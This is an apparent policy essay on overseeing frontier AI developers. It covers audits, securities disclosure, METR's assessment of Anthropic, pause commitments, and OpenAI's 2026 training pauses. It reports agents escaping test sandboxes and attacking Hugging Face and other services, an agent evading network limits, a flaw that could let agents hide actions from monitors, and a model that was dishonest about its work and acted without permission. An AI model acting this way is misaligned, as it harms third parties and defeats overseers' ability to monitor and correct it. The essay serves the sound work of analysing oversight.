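In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft differs from the state laws mainly in requiring large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to company records, staff and systems. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department would oversee the auditing organisations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

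The sponsors later split up the draft, and its rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its requirements as model cards (short public descriptions of each model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with duties varying by developer size. Judging by these summaries, outsiders would learn much more about safety plans than commercial ones. Companies would publish how they manage severe risks, but the summaries include nothing about a schedule for the next training run.

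The bill's prospects are uncertain. On 17 September it was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He told an industry conference that Congress could combine it with related bills in time for a floor vote in December. Pistillo and colleagues still treated it as a proposal in November. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal regulation of AI proposed so far but said it would be hard to get through Congress without weakening it.

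Anthropic also sent Congress a draft bill, which leaked. thezvi considers it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some places and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. The main trade-off in the federal debate is between the benefits of a national law and the state protections it would replace. One national rule would be cheaper to follow than several state laws, and auditors with full access would be an improvement. But if Congress replaced California's internal-use summaries with a reporting duty that started only at release, the federal government would get less warning than California does now.

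### What investors can demand

Securities law is older than any of these rules and requires more disclosure about a developer's finances. A company listed in the United States must publish audited annual accounts and interim accounts, and must disclose certain major events, usually within four business days. Its managers must also discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its results, and the cash it needs to meet its commitments. These disclosures let outsiders follow what Anthropic owes its suppliers.

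The duties depend on *materiality*, which means whether a reasonable investor would think a fact important. A six-week delay to a training run is probably material if it threatens next year's sales, but may not be if the current model is selling well. A worrying safety test result could matter a great deal to the public but have too little financial effect to be material.

The law generally doesn't require a company to publish its internal budget or forecasts. If it does publish a forecast, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives it a *safe harbour*, or protection from private lawsuits, as long as it labels the forecast as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even if those warnings are missing or inadequate, the person suing has to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations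 without being sued whenever they were wrong.

The safe harbour does not apply to initial public offerings, so it did not cover the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus, but it can cover forecasts the company makes now that its shares are trading. It never covers statements of present or past fact. Suppose a developer announces that its chips have arrived and that it expects to start training in June. If training starts in September, the forecast is probably protected. If the chips hadn't arrived, the developer made a false statement of fact, and a warning that deliveries "may" be late wouldn't protect the developer.

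Listing also changes who hears a company's forecasts. In September, Anthropic could privately tell its existing shareholders to expect another profit. A listed company that gives selected investors important information like this generally has to make it public. Private developers have no such duty. Even listed developers can omit commercially sensitive terms from the contracts they file if those terms aren't material.

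Disclosures under securities law therefore give officials good information about past spending and signed commitments but reveal little about plans. Lawyers who want to avoid lawsuits also have little reason to recommend a precise forecast when a vague one will satisfy investors. Officials need a different law to find out how much compute a developer expects to use for its next model.

### How to check a reported figure

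Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it used 120 million chip-hours at one site in a quarter, and that none of its training runs was large enough to report. An auditor can start by checking these claims against records that exist for other reasons, such as the log that assigns jobs to chips, the electricity bill and the delivery notes for hardware. Falsifying all of these consistently is harder than changing a number in a report, because different people and companies keep them.

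The electricity bill gives a rough check. If each chip uses 1.5 kW including cooling, 120 million chip-hours should use 180 gigawatt-hours. If the bill shows 324 gigawatt-hours, the extra 144 could have powered another 96 million chip-hours. On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than enough for a run that California's law would cover. There may be an innocent explanation, because idle chips also use power and the 1.5 kW figure may be wrong. The auditor can narrow the possibilities with purchase records. If they show 100,000 chips at the site, the site could have supplied at most 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. That equals the total calculated from the bill, so the next step is to check the job logs for the missing hours.

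These checks are much better at verifying how much compute a developer used than what it was for. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. If a developer spends 5 per cent of its compute on work that everyone would call safety research and another 15 per cent on work with both safety and commercial purposes, it could report a safety share of 5 or 20 per cent without lying. An auditor would need a definition written in advance and a random sample of jobs to classify independently. Staff could also run a few jobs of known size and purpose to check whether the developer's records describe them correctly. Pistillo and colleagues note that American clinical laboratories face a similar test when they process samples whose results the testers already know.

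An *internal audit* team can do routine checks throughout the year. Its members are employees, but they should report to a committee of directors rather than to the managers whose figures they examine. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have this function, while Nasdaq does not. Internal auditors can see far more than a visiting regulator and already understand the company's systems. But they depend on the company for their pay and promotion, so outsiders should repeat a sample of their checks.

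A lapse at Anthropic shows the value of routine tests. The company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The lapse affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An internal auditor who each week sent a question the filters should block through every route to the model would probably have found the problem quickly.

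Whistleblowers can reveal problems that no auditor thought to look for. California forbids large developers to punish staff who manage critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger, and requires an anonymous internal channel. Engineers or accountants outside that group must rely on more general employment law. If someone's information leads to a large enough penalty, the US securities regulator can pay them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. That gives finance staff a strong incentive to report false accounts, but there is no equivalent reward for reporting a false safety figure that investors wouldn't care about.

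### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most extensive outside examination of a frontier developer's research so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic let them interview employees and see data on training, compute and models that it had not released. Judging by uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, Anthropic also shared forecasts of future models' results, so METR could see something of the company's plans.

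To measure the rate of progress, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering its other evidence, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Under that range, a year brings the progress that used to take between just under 16 months and three years.

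The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed its own higher estimate to the newer, unreleased models. Someone relying on the products on sale would have seen less of the acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this estimate was. Researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly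 because staff had given them little thought.

The findings bear on the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns AI causing two years of 2018–2024 progress to happen in one. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as implying that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Epoch AI's industry-wide figures help explain how people could disagree. Suppose Anthropic's models had been improving at 14 points a year and now improve at 28, with AI responsible for 80 per cent of the increase. AI then adds about 11 points a year. That is more than the total rate before April 2024, roughly 7.4 points a year, so on one reading Anthropic is well past the threshold. But without AI the rate would have been about 17 points, so AI has raised it by only two-thirds. If the policy requires AI to double the pace that would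 have occurred without it, Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold.

METR listed reasons why its assessment might be wrong. The index uses tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement in more open-ended work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But further automation could speed up research even more. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements.

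Readers can't settle these doubts themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, although METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that explaining what caused the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers speed up too. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its policy.

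The assessment was still very valuable because METR could contradict the company's public account, which no outsider could have done from the public report alone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

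METR had already shown in May that a reviewer's verdict can depend on which evidence it may consider. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A reviewer limited to the original evidence would therefore have had to reject a conclusion that was probably correct. METR also recommended larger staff surveys with more precise answers, and indicators that would give earlier warning.

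The amount of compute Anthropic devotes to safety remains unverified. METR had planned to check it, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this task "was removed from scope midway". They don't give a reason or say who made the decision. The omission is unfortunate because faster capability research is less worrying if safety research is keeping up. The public has an independent estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but must rely on the company's own account of how much compute goes to safety.

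### Keeping the evaluators independent

Anthropic's next arrangement gives METR a more permanent role. Six METR employees will work as embedded evaluators, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't stop publication and can require redactions only in limited categories set in advance. This is a clear improvement on the November assessment, where any non-public fact could be removed from the report. Anthropic could still hide a lot if the categories are broad, so it should publish their exact wording.

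The evaluators are not allowed to own shares in Anthropic or take its money. METR's *Featured Research* adds that METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though developers give it free access to models. Free access is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but an evaluator could still lose it. METR also needs developers to invite it back. After an earlier review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a company trying to game them.

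Financial auditors in theory have a worse conflict of interest, since the companies they audit pay them. They stay reasonably honest because they need a licence, follow common standards and can face lawsuits or sanctions for bad work. The June draft in Congress would copy part of this by licensing AI auditors. It would be better still if a regulator chose the auditor and paid it from a levy on all large developers, so that the auditor could not lose its next contract for writing a critical report. Suitable auditors would be hard to find, because few experts can examine a frontier training programme, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to.

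### Secrecy, competition and cost

McCandlish's argument against publishing research secrets is strong. If METR had explained in detail why Anthropic's progress doubled, rivals could have copied what Anthropic did, and the report would have worsened the problem it described. But the argument applies only to publication. A company could still follow Belfield's suggestion and give sensitive information to its government alone.

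Pistillo and colleagues recommend confidential reporting of this kind for research automation. They want the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a common standard quickly, so that developers stop choosing their own measures. Independent assessors or officials would check the reports. This seems the best available compromise, but officials would hold information that spies and rivals badly want. They may also hesitate to act on a worrying report if their own policy is to stay ahead of other countries, and the public wouldn't know that the report existed. Publishing whether each developer filed on time, and whether an assessor agreed with the figures, would limit that problem while revealing little of value to competitors.

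Cost is a weak objection to reporting and audit requirements. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to cover at most 15 companies and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year. Even at $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year for the whole industry. Independent audits would cost much more, because assessors have to learn how a company's systems work, and METR's assessment took 11 weeks. But a developer that spends $108 million a day on compute can afford them. The full duties should apply only to the largest companies, because the burden is more serious for smaller ones.

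Competition law matters most when developers share plans with each other. If three companies exchanged the dates of their next training runs, they could use the information to agree on a slower pace or to avoid competing on price. The June draft would renew legal protection for companies that share information on cyber vulnerabilities and incidents. This is useful for safety, but the protection wouldn't cover comparing production schedules.

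Publishing only totals can reduce these risks, but it works badly in such a small industry. Suppose three developers spend $30 billion on research compute between them. One that spent $12 billion knows that its two rivals spent $18 billion together. If one rival is listed and its accounts imply that it spent $10 billion, the other must have spent $8 billion. As a rule of thumb, American competition authorities once treated a health-care survey as safe if a third party ran it, the data were at least three months old, at least five providers took part and none supplied more than 25 per cent of any figure. They withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because modern software can extract more from combined data. A survey of frontier AI developers would have had difficulty meeting these conditions anyway, since one or two companies could easily exceed 25 per cent.

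Totals are more useful for incidents than for spending. California's emergency office will publish yearly summaries of safety incidents from 2027 without naming the developers. Joint assessments are another option. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The four companies accepted the assessment because they all faced the same process, so none had to reveal its problems alone.

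For spending and schedules, delaying publication would probably work better than combining companies' figures. A developer could file its expected dates, compute and capabilities with the government before a training run, and a year later the government could publish the forecast beside the result. By then, rivals would gain little from the dates, but everyone could see how well the developer had predicted its own progress.

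## What happens when a programme departs from its plan?

Usually little happens. Managers explain the variance, or they change the plan and carry on. US law requires the Pentagon to cancel a weapons programme whose costs have grown too far unless it can justify continuing, and it has continued most of them. Frontier AI developers face fewer rules that require them to act. OpenAI paused training twice between July and October 2026, and it dropped a model it had planned to release, but it made most of these decisions by judgement, after something had gone wrong.

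### Six responses

| Response | When it makes sense | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | The variance is small or has a one-off cause | The programme's manager; directors can demand it |
| Re-baseline | The programme's aims have changed | The owner of the baseline, ideally with board approval |
| Add resources | More money, staff or chips would shorten the critical path | Executives within their budgets, the board above them |
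| Narrow the scope | Part of the result is worth having without the rest | Executives, and customers if a contract promised them more |
| Pause | Someone needs time to find or fix a fault | Staff on call, executives, the board, sometimes a court |
| Stop | The finished work would be worth less than the cost of finishing it, or would be too dangerous | The chief executive or the board; lenders can force it by refusing money |

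Adding resources often fails to get a delayed programme back on schedule. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large IBM software project, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop and teach the newcomers. Extra chips can shorten a training run, but they don't help if the run is waiting for a security fix.

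OpenAI narrowed the scope of a release in September. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a small group of testers would have access to the GPT-6 Astra model's most advanced hacking abilities. The restriction gave OpenAI time to test these abilities, the riskiest part of the model, while ordinary customers used the rest.

Whoever can act fastest should have the power to pause the programme, since a mistaken pause of an hour does little harm. The decision to restart can wait for someone more senior. Managers left to choose will often prefer to explain a departure from the plan rather than act on it, especially if they are persisting with a failing course because of what they have already put into it (escalation of commitment). Some organisations therefore use a *trigger*, a value or event fixed in advance that obliges someone to respond.

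### The Nunn-McCurdy rule

The best-known trigger for cost is a US law of 1982, named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy. It applies to major weapons programmes and uses *unit cost*, the cost of a programme divided by the number of missiles, ships or aircraft it will buy, after removing inflation. The Pentagon calculates this with and without development costs, and growth in either figure can cause a breach:

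| | Above the current baseline | Above the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a missile's original cost baseline was $100 million and officials later reset it to $130 million. If the estimate then rises to $155 million, it is 19 per cent above the current baseline, which alone would be a significant breach. It is also 55 per cent above the original baseline, which makes the breach critical.

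After a significant breach, the Army, Navy or Air Force has to notify Congress and explain the increase. A critical breach has much greater consequences under the version that Congress tightened in 2009. The Secretary of Defense has to find the root cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, of finishing a modified version, and of the alternatives. He then has to cancel the programme unless he certifies five things to Congress:

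- The programme is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would provide an acceptable capability.
- The Pentagon's independent cost office considers the new estimate reasonable.
- The programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control further cost growth.

Even if he certifies all five, the Pentagon has to restructure the programme and withdraw its latest formal approval, which the programme then has to earn again.

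GAO counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2011, in 47 of 134 programmes, and 39 of the breaches were critical. Most programmes continue after a breach, but the Pentagon cancelled the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 after the price of each aircraft had risen from about $8.6 million to $14.5 million. The Sentinel nuclear missile is more typical. The Air Force reported a critical breach in January 2024, and in July the Pentagon put the total cost at about $141 billion, 81 per cent above its 2020 estimate. The Pentagon certified the programme to continue, but withdrew its earlier approval and ordered a restructuring. Most of the cost growth came from the launch sites and control systems, not the missile.

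The rule may still be useful despite this survival rate, since fear of a breach may hold some costs down and a programme can be worth finishing even after a large overrun. But the Pentagon is judging its own programmes, and it can easily certify almost any weapon as "essential to national security". An AI developer's chief executive could just as easily certify that the next model was essential to the company.

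AI developers should still copy the default, under which work stops unless a named person signs a statement that others can later check. They should also measure against the original baseline. The timing suits data centres better than models, since Sentinel's review took 172 days, almost six times as long as the 29-day training run described earlier.

Unit cost can also mislead. The Navy's Zumwalt destroyer crossed the critical threshold in 2010 largely because the Navy had cut its order from ten ships to three, which spread the development cost over fewer ships. If a developer used cost per gigawatt as its trigger, a sensible decision to cancel half its sites could set off the trigger. A single model has no comparable unit, and a cost trigger would not detect that a model had become dangerous ahead of schedule.

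### Shares that depend on delivered chips

Some contracts have terms that adjust automatically with progress. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a *warrant* (a right to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

OpenAI earns the shares in stages. According to AMD's filing, the first stage vests after delivery of the first gigawatt, and the whole warrant vests only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to hit a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones. The warrant expires in October 2030. At $600 a share, all 160 million would be worth $96 billion.

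This gives OpenAI a strong incentive to keep buying. Suppose the first gigawatt earned a sixth of the shares and AMD traded at $200. Those shares would be worth about $5.3 billion, and OpenAI would get none of them at 0.95 gigawatts. It might install the last 50 megawatts even if it no longer needed them. The warrant is also a poor measure of whether the programme is on schedule, because these terms don't penalise a delay that ends before 2030. And OpenAI could take every chip on time and still miss out on shares because AMD's share price was too low.

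AMD repeated the arrangement with Meta in February 2026. Evertiq's *AMD and Meta sign multi-year deal for up to 6GW* (2026) describes another warrant for 160 million shares, again tied to chip shipments and share prices. Under both agreements, the first gigawatt was due to start arriving in the second half of 2026.

TensorWave became the first publicly named specialist cloud supplier to OpenAI's programme on 16 November, when it announced that it would provide 457 megawatts for six years. The company presents this as about 8 per cent of the 6 gigawatts in the OpenAI-AMD plan. However, Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) points out that the companies haven't disclosed whether the capacity counts towards that total. None of it is due before 2027. TensorWave has 35 megawatts installed now and plans to operate more than 450 by early 2028, about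 a 13-fold increase in little more than a year. Even if all 457 megawatts count, they make up less than half of the gigawatt that OpenAI needs for its first shares. Investors should track booked capacity separately from working capacity.

### Promises to pause

Safety plans use a different kind of trigger, called an *if-then commitment*. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, it will have stated protections in place or stop. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it won't release the model until its filters reliably block such requests. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what to do if a model shows such an ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies all included conditions for halting both development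 and deployment if protections were inadequate.

Anthropic made such a promise in 2023, covering training as well as release, and dropped it in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Another, more practical argument for the change is that a company that has promised to stop at a certain line has a strong reason to conclude that its models haven't crossed it.

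Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that without a fixed point at which development stops, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The new condition also fails if two developers are a few weeks apart, because neither has a significant lead and so neither would pause, even if both thought the next model was too dangerous to train.

Anthropic is right that a lone pause may achieve little, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic could have kept the promise and made it conditional on rivals passing the same test, with an outsider judging whether they had. Instead, Anthropic itself decides what counts as a significant lead.

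OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, contains a similar exception. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to establish that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and then announce the change.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

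In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. This table sets out what it did over the next ten weeks:

| Decision | Signal | Time to act | Condition for restarting | Fixed trigger? |
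|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Hugging Face attack | A week to identify the agents; the pause's start date is unclear | Better isolation and monitoring | No |
| Restrict work on Astra, 7 August | Early evidence of "Critical" hacking ability | Before the finding was final | Move each job to a more secure system | Mostly |
| Hold the largest planned run until 28 August | The attack and the Astra evidence | Unclear | New safety and security requirements | No |
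| Stop one training run, 20 September | An agent reached the internet | About 2.5 hours after a person acknowledged the alert | None; OpenAI abandoned the model | Yes, but staff acted late |
| Pause the most capable models | The same incident | Five days at most | Confirm the repair and test the system again | Partly |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Poor results in safety tests | Unclear | None; train a successor | Unclear |

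OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August decisions. After the attack, the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored each kind of work once that work was secure enough. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. These decisions were sensible, but OpenAI wrote many of the new requirements while the work was on hold, so nobody could have used its plans to predict when the largest run would resume.

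The Astra decision came closest to following a trigger. The Preparedness Framework already defined a Critical level for hacking, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached that level and tightened its controls. It confirmed the finding on 1 September. If it had waited for confirmation, work would have continued under the old rules for another 25 days.

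It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its policy required. The April 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate protections. In August, OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its stricter security requirements and kept a significant number of other jobs paused. This complied with the old wording only if those requirements already amounted to adequate protection.

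The decision to release Astra two days after the Critical finding rested partly on tests with planted targets. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack these targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations. Both results could be right, since the tests were different. A release rule based on only one of them could easily have led to the opposite decision.

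On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours after they began reviewing the alert. Under the rules OpenAI had published in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. If this was a highest-priority alert, they missed that limit by about two hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run didn't stop automatically as expected and that staff were confused about whether it should have stopped.

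The wider pause that followed had a better basis than the one in August. OpenAI had written a *safety case*, a structured argument that the training was safe, based on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Once that assumption proved false, the argument no longer justified any similar run. OpenAI also published its conditions for restarting while the pause was still in force.

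Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident, but OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run, so the wider pause may have been shorter. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its systems. The agents found new ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, which suggests that fixing only the original gap would have been a mistake.

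OpenAI decided for itself that it had met its conditions, and announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

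OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (The Korea Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without permission. It was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had trouble making a model more persistent without also making it overstep its instructions.

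OpenAI hasn't published the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether it set one before seeing the results. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The commercial cost seems to have been modest. OpenAI planned to train further from the same base model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after the earliest possible release date for 6.1.

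OpenAI has since tried to replace some of this judgement with rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under these guidelines, the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have a veto over a run. A colleague would look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, which addresses part of what went wrong on 20 September.

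thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, and would count an attempted escape as an incident even if the controls blocked it. This second change is especially worthwhile, because a blocked attempt gives a warning before any harm occurs. The guidelines also leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from there to release. But it said only that the company's safety advisers and a board committee "may" examine the decisions, so an outsider still can't tell which decisions would reach the board.

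### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose 10 of 100 programmes are off course. An alarm that detects 80 per cent of them will catch 8 and miss 2. If it also sounds for 20 per cent of the 90 programmes that are on course, it will produce 18 false alarms. Only 8 of the 26 alarms, about 31 per cent, will be correct. False alarms outnumber true ones because most programmes are on course. If only one programme in 1,000 were off course, about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

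Reviewing each alarm before acting on it would remove many of the false ones. If the reviewers were as accurate as the alarm and their mistakes were independent of its mistakes, they would confirm on average 6.4 of the 8 true alarms and 3.6 of the 18 false ones. About 64 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. But the company would act on only 6.4 of the 10 troubled programmes, and would act later.

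Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a pause, C, and the harm that a justified pause prevents, H. Pausing at every alarm yields a net benefit of 8H − 26C, while waiting for the review yields 6.4H − 10C. Ignoring the cost of the review and any harm that happens during it, pausing at once is better only if H is more than ten times C.

For a data centre that seems to be over budget, a pause might cost $100 million and a justified one might save $300 million. Across the 100 programmes, pausing at every alarm would lose $200 million and reviewing first would gain $920 million, so a slow review like Nunn-McCurdy's suits this problem. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits an agent that may be attacking another company. Staff should stop such an agent before investigating, because an hour's pause would lose very little and the harm from an attack could be enormous.

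People can also game a trigger. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing a run by December has a reason to call an alert a false alarm. Under OpenAI's guidelines, senior leaders' performance assessments would hold them responsible for the safety case and the response to incidents. This could make them more careful, but they may also report fewer incidents if reporting one reduces their pay. It would be better to reward early reporting and penalise concealment.

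Test results can be unreliable even if nobody intends to cheat. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public hacking test, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further work. Vague wording is another problem. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so OpenAI could easily have denied that Astra had reached it. OpenAI decided that Astra had, but a company in a tighter race might decide otherwise.

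### Slowing down together

In mid-August, OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its protections were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. So companies can pause despite competition, at least for short periods.

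A developer that is two months ahead of its closest rival keeps most of its lead if it pauses for 11 days, but falls four months behind if it pauses for six months. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is therefore much stronger for long pauses, which a serious alignment failure might require.

In September, Amodei proposed a way round this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for embedded evaluators at developers, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, which was the easiest step because each company can take it alone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could define common tests and restart conditions.

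thezvi suggested something less formal after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Anthropic had the stronger model, so it could hold back its next large one until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. He didn't want Anthropic to announce this, because an agreement between rivals to delay products could break competition law. But a rival can't respond to restraint that it doesn't know about.

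A law could solve both problems. If an independent assessor found a specified dangerous ability, the law could require every large developer to delay its next large training run until the assessor confirmed that the protections worked. The developers wouldn't need a private agreement, and none would fall behind the others by complying. The law wouldn't cover developers in other countries, which is why Amodei's proposal includes international cooperation.

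Existing powers to halt a model are much weaker. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, and to fine one that refuses. It has no comparably clear power over a model that a company trains and uses only in the United States. No US law gives an agency a general power to stop a training run, and California's frontier law relies on fines. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

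Florida is trying to use the courts instead. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI, and in September he asked for a preliminary injunction that would stop the company from developing new models without additional safeguards. A judge can grant such an order before a full trial, but generally only if the state is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't compensate for. Some critics also doubt that the order would be compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. That position benefits OpenAI, but it is reasonable, because an order against one developer would leave its rivals free to carry on.
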